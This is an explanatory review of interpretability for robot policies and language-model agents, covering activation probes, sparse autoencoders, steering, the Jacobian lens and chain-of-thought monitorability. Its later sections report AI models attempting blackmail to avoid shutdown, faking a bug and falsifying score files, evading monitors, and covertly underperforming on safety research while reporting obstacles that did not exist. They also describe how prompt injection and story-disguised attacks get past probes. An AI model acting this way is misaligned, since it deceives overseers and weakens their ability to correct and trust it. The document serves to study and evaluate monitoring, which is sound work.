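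They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a physical UR10e arm. When the prompt told the arm to put a soft toy in a bowl but they injected the activations for stacking blocks, it reached for the blocks in all 26 runs. When they swapped the two tasks, the arm followed the injected one in 18 of 26 runs, and the other 8 runs went wrong after it failed to grasp the toy. With no injection, or with a random direction injected, the arm did the task not in its prompt in 1 of 97 runs.

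Finally, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its place in the recording. In all 50 injected runs, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on empty air, or on the wrong block if they had put one there. The 95% interval for this rate is 93% to 100%.

### Does this explain why policies fail when objects move?

Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies learn "coordinate-bound motor programs". On this account, the policy uses the camera image to recognise the task, then sends the arm to where the object was in training, largely regardless of where the object is now. Such a policy would do well on standard LIBERO but fail when objects move, as π0.5 mostly did on LIBERO-PRO.

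The injection results support this account less strongly than they appear to. π0.5's action expert has 18 layers, and Grant and colleagues overwrote the last two, which leaves very little computation before the motor command. They note that when they also reused the random noise from the recorded run, the simulated policy output exactly the recorded action. The intervention is therefore close to playing back recorded motor commands. Even a policy that located every object perfectly would go to the old position under this intervention, because the recorded activations already contain the result of processing the old scene.

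The robot arm also provides evidence against the account. Without injection, the same policy reached the displaced object, so π0.5 did use the camera to decide where to go, at least on this robot and for these tasks. Grant and colleagues take this to mean that the fixed coordinates belong to the injected program. If they are right, the 50 runs cannot explain why an ordinary policy fails when someone moves an object.

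Some of their other results are relevant to ordinary policies. On one long LIBERO task, π0.5 failed all 25 runs in one block of starting layouts but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring blocks. X-VLA and SmolVLA also failed all 25 runs in that block, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 23. We would expect this if the three failing policies had learned movements that don't fit those layouts, although the result covers only one task. In another test, changing the object's name in the instruction did not significantly change where π0.5's arm ended up. This suggests that the policy does not use the name to choose a target, but the objects were in their usual places, so the test is weak evidence of how the policy behaves when they are moved.

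Grant and colleagues cite a rival explanation from Huang and colleagues (2026), who attribute similar failures to changes in the image encoder during fine-tuning. Grant and colleagues reply that the fault must come later, because their probes find the relevant information intact, with over 99% accuracy. However, the 99% figure is for reading the type of prompt. To rule out a fault in the image encoder, a probe would have to read the moved object's new position.

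Researchers could test this more directly by moving an object different distances, running the policy without altering its activations, and recording whether the arm goes to the old position, the new one or somewhere else. They could then patch earlier layers to find where the new position gets lost. Shifting the whole scene, including the robot, would also help distinguish a fixed position in the room from one relative to the other objects. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have not done this.

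### Sparse autoencoders

A layer of π0.5's action expert produces 1,024 numbers for each action it is planning, and few of them mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites them as a small number of active features chosen from a much larger set. Grant and colleagues used the form

z = TopK(W(h − b)), ĥ = Wᵀz + b

where h is the original activation, z the list of features and ĥ the reconstruction. TopK keeps the 64 largest values and sets the rest to zero. With eight times as many features as activations, z has 8,192 entries, of which at most 64 are active. The hope is that each one stands for something recognisable, such as opening a drawer.

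The usual quality measure is how much of the variation in the activations survives:

R² = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the mean activation. A behavioural test is stricter. It puts ĥ in place of h while the robot works and counts successes.

A policy can fail when it runs on activations reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), even if R² is high. π0.5 plans 50 actions at a time. In one version of their experiment, Grant and colleagues averaged the activations over those 50 positions, trained an SAE on the averages, and copied the reconstructed average back to every position. R² was above 0.95, but task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. For example, if the activations at three positions are 2, 5 and 8, an SAE can reconstruct their average of 5 perfectly, but writing it back gives 5, 5 and 5, and the policy can no longer distinguish reaching for an object from letting it go. R²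 does not measure this loss because it compares the SAE's output with the average, not with the original activations.

Averaging is only one of the causes. The next table includes SAEs that handled each position separately, and gives the error as a share of the variation.

| Model | Success without SAE | Reconstruction error, separate positions | Success, separate positions | Success, averaged positions |
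|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 1.8% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 7.2% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 0.8% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 0.2% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 1.0% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

X-VLA's SAEs had about one-ninth the reconstruction error of OpenVLA-OFT's, yet X-VLA's success rate fell by 45 points, compared with 15 for OpenVLA-OFT. R² weights each direction by its variance, but a policy may depend heavily on a direction that varies little. If a direction with 1% of the variance controls when the gripper closes, an SAE can omit it and still have an R² of 0.99.

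The effect of reconstruction error also depends on how the model's output is used. The original OpenVLA rounds each action to one of 256 values, and a small error can change which value it picks. SAEs with an R² of 0.87 to 0.96 reduced the model's success rate to 0% at every layer except the last.

Researchers can avoid much of the damage by keeping the original activation and adding only the changes they make to the features. In single tests, this raised the success rate with averaged SAEs from 3.3% to 100% on X-VLA and from 0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT. The method is sensible for experiments that edit features, but it keeps everything the SAE failed to capture, so success with it is not evidence that the features describe the policy completely.

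The names given to features also need testing. When Grant and colleagues removed single features they had linked to a concept, success did not change in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. They think policies spread each concept over several features. Alternatively, some of the features may not affect the behaviour their names suggest. Grant and colleagues did find that some features encode general movements without a clear meaning.

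### Steering real robots

If an explanation identifies the part of a network that controls speed, changing that part should change the robot's speed. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, searched π0-FAST, a version of π0, for neurons whose outputs resembled words such as "slow" or "high". They then fixed those neurons at a chosen value while a UR5 arm moved toys, running each setting 10 times.

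The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect, as did random ones. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast. That could be right, but they did not predict it beforehand, and without that explanation the method worked for two of the four concepts. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered actions while the computer calculated what the steered ones would have been. The robot therefore never moved slowly, and it is unknown whether it would have finished the task if it had.

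Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, tried to make π0.5 more successful in unfamiliar scenes. For each task, they collected up to 10 successful and 10 failed runs and trained linear classifiers to recognise failure from the activations. They used a classifier's weights v as a steering direction and changed an activation r to

r + s·α·(‖r‖/‖v‖)·v

where α is the strength and s is +1 or −1. On 15 LIBERO-PRO tasks, average success rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. A random direction gave 44.0%. They had chosen tasks on which π0.5 already succeeded between about 10% and 85% of the time, so the gain doesn't apply to tasks that it always fails.

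On a physical robot with a changed background, the number of successful runs rose from 12 to 22 of 50 for removing a memory module from a circuit board, and from 6 to 16 of 50 for unplugging a USB connector. The combined success rate rose from 18% to 38%, with a 95% interval for the difference of about 8 to 32 points. This is the best evidence in these studies that access to a policy's internals can improve a real robot's performance.

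The steering result is much weaker evidence that anyone understands the policy. The paper defines v as pointing towards failure, so one would expect steering to help with s = −1. In 6 of the 15 simulated tasks and in both physical ones, Lei and colleagues instead used s = +1, which pushes the activations towards what the classifier labels as failure. They chose the sign and strength by trial. They interpret v as representing some factor that a task may need more or less of, and they point out that a direction can predict failure without causing it.

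The directions did not always carry over to other versions of the same task either. A direction from one version of a task that involved putting a bowl on a plate raised success on another version from 62% to 86%. But a direction for picking up alphabet soup, learned after objects had swapped places, lowered success from about 59% without steering to 46% when the background changed instead. The robot had confused the soup with butter in one setting and with salad dressing in the other.

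### Have explanations predicted failures in advance?

Classifiers can recognise failure from activations fairly well. Lei and colleagues trained classifiers with an average AUROC of 0.88. Grant and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.97 for predicting success in OpenVLA-OFT, and an accuracy of 96.4% for GR00T N1.5. The accuracy figure needs a baseline, because GR00T succeeded in about 84% of its ordinary runs and always guessing "success" might be nearly as accurate.

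These classifiers detect failures more than they forecast them. Lei and colleagues labelled time steps as failing from the moment the arm left the region that successful runs had passed through. A classifier trained on such labels learns to recognise that a run has already gone wrong, as Sentinel does. It also needs examples of failure on the same task, so the robot has to fail at that task before the classifier can be trained.

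Grant and colleagues list three predictions of their account. The benchmarks had already shown one of these, that moving objects will cause failures. They also predict that more varied training data will make policies harder to override, but this is still open because they varied only the number of demonstrations, which had no effect. They offer rules for diagnosis as well, for example that an arm moving confidently to the wrong place points to a fault in the action expert. They derived these rules from failures they caused by injecting activations, and have not tested them on natural failures with known causes.

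A fair test would give researchers a policy and a list of new scenes, and ask them to predict from the policy's internals which scenes it will fail in. Their predictions would have to beat simple ones that need no access to the network. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, an object's distance from its usual position already predicted failure well. None of the VLA studies discussed here makes this comparison.

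### What aviation and automotive guidance asks for

The 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes explanations for the people who develop, certify or investigate a system from explanations for the people who use it. An investigator may have months to study a failure, whereas a pilot may have seconds to decide whether to follow an advisory. EASA wants both kinds of explanations to be understandable, relevant and reliable, but it leaves the choice of method to the applicant.

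Rules for cars put more weight on records of events. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a car to store when the system was switched on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. NHTSA's questions to Tesla about its degradation detection system are similar. They concern thresholds, error counts and delays, so engineers can answer them from logs without knowing what any activation represents.

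An investigator could tell from logs that a car failed to brake, but not whether the network missed the pedestrian or was relying on a dashboard light. An explanation based on the network's activations might distinguish the two, if it were reliable in EASA's sense. A manufacturer that offered a saliency map as evidence would have to show, at a minimum, that the map changes when the network's weights do. To support a claim about why the car failed to brake, the manufacturer would also have to change the supposed cause and show that the car then behaves differently.

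## Reading the internal states of language model agents

Researchers developed probes, activation patching and sparse autoencoders largely on language models and only later applied them to robot policies. These tools are therefore well defined for language model agents, and a developer with the weights can run them. It is harder to establish whether the tools predict failures in use. An agent may take hundreds of steps to fix a program or clear an inbox, so a concept that a probe detects at one step is useful evidence only if it helps someone predict or change what the agent does over the whole task.

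### Activation probes as misuse alarms

Developers like probes as monitors because they need little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so only the probe has to be run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They estimate that the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read every request.

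The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores over all n tokens:

score = (1/n)·Σ wᵀhⱼ

Averaging scores across tokens can miss a harmful request in a long input. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 10, each ordinary token scores −1, and the alarm sounds when the average is above 0. A prompt with 200 tokens of each kind averages 4.5. If the same 200 harmful tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, most of it ordinary code, the average is −0.998, almost the same as the −1 for harmless code.

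Using the highest token score avoids the dilution caused by averaging, but then any one of 900,000 tokens can cause a false alarm. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues take a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and use the highest average.

| Monitor | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, attacks over several turns | Missed, attacks rewritten as stories |
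|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe, highest token | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Probe, highest window | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

A better design was enough to handle the shift to long prompts, since the windowed probe had seen none in training. The probe did much worse than Flash on the stories, which another Gemini model wrote to disguise each attack. Kramár and colleagues also let the attacking model revise its text after each failure. This was not significantly more effective, but they still regard adaptive attacks as unsolved.

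Combining the two kinds of monitor gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the error bars are wide. The probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to Flash. These results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini in public use.

### Predicting an agent's next actions

The Gemini probes evaluate what a user asks for. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether activations can predict what an agent will do. A small agent built on Qwen2.5-7B worked through AgentDojo tasks. Just after the agent received a tool result containing adversarial instructions, and before it acted, a probe used its activations to predict whether it would carry out the attacker's goal in the rest of the run. Gao ran each case ten times because an agent's choices vary between runs.

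One version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.92. Gao set its threshold on separate cases, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once.

The two results are compatible because AUROC compares all pairs of runs, while an alarm depends only on the few runs with the highest scores. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per attempt or per case. A case with ten attempts has ten chances of a false alarm, so a 5% rate per attempt would become 40% per case if the attempts were independent.

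A second version, which read only the last token, did better at the threshold meant for 10% false alarms. It caught 20 of the 38 cases but raised false alarms in 14 of 75, or 18.7%. Gao calculates that chance would produce such an excess less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The two sets involved different user tasks, and that shift apparently made the threshold unreliable.

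A monitor given only the text the agent had read caught 22 of the 38 cases, with 15 false alarms, so activations added nothing measurable here. They helped more in predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. Adding them to the text monitor raised detection from 61% to 72% at the 5% setting. For recognising high-stakes requests, adding them raised detection from 38% to 64%, but the text monitor in that test used only word patterns.

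Calibration also needs more data than many agent benchmarks provide. If m harmless cases set the threshold at their highest score, the threshold is too low only when all m scores fall below the true 95th percentile. To keep the chance of that at 5% or less,

0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ 59

This gives 95% confidence in the particular threshold chosen. The conformal guarantee requires at least 19 runs and does not provide that confidence. Gao's test of a web agent had 23 harmless calibration cases, too few for any threshold to qualify.

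In the agent tests, Gao studied only one layer of one small model and, on AgentDojo, one kind of attack. The 38 cases fell short of the 40 he had required in advance. This evidence is too limited to conclude that activation monitors fail in general, but it does show that a high AUROC doesn't prove a monitor is ready for use.

### Words a model is disposed to say

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought of and labelled. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in July, describes the Jacobian lens, a method that needs no labels.

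The lens starts from a question about cause and effect: if an activation h at layer ℓ and position t changes slightly, how does the last layer change, at that position and at every later position t′? The answer is a matrix of derivatives. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 varied prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

To read a new activation, the method multiplies it by J_ℓ and applies the model's output step, which scores every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that this activation would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to say now or later. Without the averaging, the scores would mix this general tendency with the activation's effects in one particular prompt.

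They then tested whether the model uses what the lens reads. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. After they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "rugby".

In a larger test, they split the activation pattern for each concept into a part that the lens can express and a remainder. The lens part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. As with the SAEs on robot policies, a component's share of the variance was a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

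### Internal evidence in audits before release

Anthropic's auditors use a scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut the assistant down and is having an affair. The auditors count how often the model attempts blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted it in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", and repeated the runs. Explicit statements that the scenario was a test fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The 95% interval for the blackmail rate is 4% to 12%, but this assumes the runs are independent, and they came from only six prompts.

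This result meets the closed-loop standard better than a probe's accuracy does, because editing a named representation changed what the model did. It also shows that a clean behavioural score can depend partly on the model recognising that it is being tested. In the large majority of the edited runs, the model still declined, usually on ethical grounds, so recognition explains only part of its good behaviour. The edited runs were compared only with unedited runs, not with runs in which 28 unrelated directions had been removed.

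Gurnee and colleagues ran a better-controlled training experiment, in which they fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work. They then gave it 27 transcripts in which an agent had planted a software bug, and asked it for a progress report without asking it to reflect. Fine-tuning lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The same removal left the original model's score at 0.25, so the edit did not simply make any model less honest.

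During the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, researchers used the lens to examine suspicious transcripts. In one, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system kernel and decided to insert a fake one. The lens showed "panic" and then "fake" before the model wrote anything about deception. In another, the lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed false performance figures into a score file.

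Such readouts help an auditor decide where to look. They don't provide a detection rate, because the researchers chose transcripts they found interesting. It is unknown how often "fake" appears when a model is doing honest work, such as writing test data.

The lens can also pick up a model's knowledge of cheating rather than an intent to cheat. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks. When it began to answer ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked high in the lens's output, though they were essentially absent in a normal model. But the words already appeared after fine-tuning on documents describing cheating, before the reinforcement learning in which the model learned to cheat.

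Auditors can also use internal evidence to judge the tests themselves. Gurnee and colleagues built an evaluation-awareness score that compares the lens values of "fictional" and "simulation" with those of 100 unrelated words. Twelve of 16 evaluations scored higher than real coding sessions. Rewriting test prompts to resemble real use lowered the average score in all 11 test suites, and the drop was statistically significant in eight.

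The score is less suitable as an alarm. Its AUROC was 0.853, measured against labels from another interpretability tool, which may themselves be wrong. That tool flagged 0.2% of about 94,000 positions. If the scores of flagged and unflagged positions were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of unflagged positions would catch about 44% of flagged ones, and fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct by the other tool's labels.

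### Written reasoning as a second source

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A VLA model that outputs motor actions directly leaves no such record. Monitors can read the chain of thought for plans that the actions alone do not reveal, but its value depends on two properties.

Faithfulness is how well the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Researchers can test it by planting a cause. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that a professor favours option C. If the answer moves to C, the hint probably mattered, and the reasoning ought to mention it:

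faithfulness = cases that mention the hint / cases where the hint changed the answer

If 40 of 100 answers move to C and the reasoning mentions the professor in 10 of those, faithfulness is 25%. A few answers might have moved anyway, so testers should repeat the question without the hint and subtract those changes. Testers can also cut or alter the reasoning partway through. If the answer never changes, the model probably did not need the written steps.

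Monitorability is how well an observer can identify a property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. Testers create situations in which they know whether the model misbehaved, show a monitor different material, and compare detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate. If a monitor catches 60% of violations from the actions alone and 90% when it also sees the reasoning, the reasoning adds 30 percentage points. Monitorability differs from faithfulness because reasoning can omit many steps and still contain the one sentence a monitor needs, or be perfectly faithful but too short to be useful.

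At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two indirect measures in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* One is how well a model performs when it has to answer without written reasoning, since a model that can work out a plan internally doesn't need to write it down. The other is controllability, or how far a model can change its written reasoning on demand, for instance by avoiding a certain word.

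Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved models' ability to reason without writing out their steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. Inc. Russia's report on the study includes the caution that controllability does not prove intent to deceive. It also describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with long reasoning sometimes matched a stronger model with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation, so developers have a financial reason to choose the stronger one.

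### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra misbehaves, its reasoning is less likely to contain evidence of it. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability fell at most output lengths, even when the monitor was given the full context. Forkast reports that controllability rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra.

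*Astra is hard to monitor* describes two kinds of test that OpenAI ran on Astra. In one, testers did not try to influence how the model behaved towards monitors. In the other, they gave it an incentive to avoid detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as finding that Astra's successor was better at evading monitors in some tests.

Part of the concern is about Astra's architecture. Astra is a looped transformer, a design that lets a model think for longer before it writes each token, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other companies copy the technique and take it further, models might eventually reason in ways that people cannot read at all. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI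 researchers called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but fragile, according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI replies that monitoring is one of several layers of protection. It treats alignment, meaning training the model to behave well, as the main safeguard. It also extended monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools, and says developers need auditing methods that look beyond written reasoning.

The failure rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. Training and monitoring may not, because training removes the misbehaviour that developers can see, and what remains may be harder to detect. Suppose training leaves one harmful action per 1,000 tasks. A monitor that catches 90% of these would miss one per 10,000 tasks, but a monitor that catches only half would miss one per 2,000.

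Lower monitorability also makes OpenAI's evidence of better alignment harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The number of flags is the amount of misbehaviour times the share detected. If detection fell from 80% to 60% between the two models, half as many flags would mean only a third less misbehaviour. Monitors can also see the agent's actions, so detection may have fallen by much less.

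### Who can make these measurements

Computing the Jacobian lens requires the model's weights. Anthropic can apply it to Claude, and outsiders can apply it to open models, some of which already have public readouts. Outsiders can therefore check the method but not the findings about Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Gao could monitor Qwen because its weights are public. A user of a commercial model may not even see its full written reasoning.

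An outside evaluator with only this access can count blackmail attempts but cannot remove the model's representation of being tested and count again. The developer could run this analysis for the evaluator, using new scenarios the evaluator supplies. The evaluator would still have to trust that the developer tested the model it sells and reported every result.

Access can also depend on personal contacts. OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the start of October. One of them says the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. An evaluator with a legal right to the measurements would depend less on such contacts.

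### How much weight internal evidence deserves

The case for interpretability is strongest where a model may recognise that it is being tested, because running more tests does not remove the resulting bias. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In the blackmail experiment, access to the model's internal states revealed a tendency that 180 ordinary runs had missed. Researchers can also still read activations when a model writes out less of its reasoning.

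Gao offers a theoretical objection. Let O be everything the model has read, A the activations and Y what the agent does next. Because the model computes A from O,

I(Y; A | O) = 0

which means that A contains no information about Y beyond what O already provides. A good enough reader of the text could in principle predict the agent's behaviour equally well. But that reader might have to reproduce the model's own computation, which an outsider without the weights cannot do. The objection has more practical force when a text monitor matches a probe, as it did on AgentDojo.

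Interpretability methods also need behavioural tests to validate them. Gao's probe was trained on runs in which the agent had obeyed or ignored an attacker, and the blackmail result is a count of actions. A readout that shows no problem proves little by itself. Gurnee and colleagues do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring, because well-practised behaviour may bypass the representations it reads and some concepts have no single-word name.

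One of the more worrying findings about Astra came from its behaviour alone. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account of how its researchers noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They built matched coding tasks and described them as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work. In most of the original sessions, the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behaviour.

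The matched test does not show what causes the gap. Marcus Williams, quoted by Mowshowitz, suggests that the model finds such tasks dubious and does not want to refuse openly. He says there is no evidence of a strategy. Researchers with access to the weights could test this explanation by removing the directions that represent doubt about the task and checking whether the gap closes. As a control, they could remove an equal number of unrelated directions.
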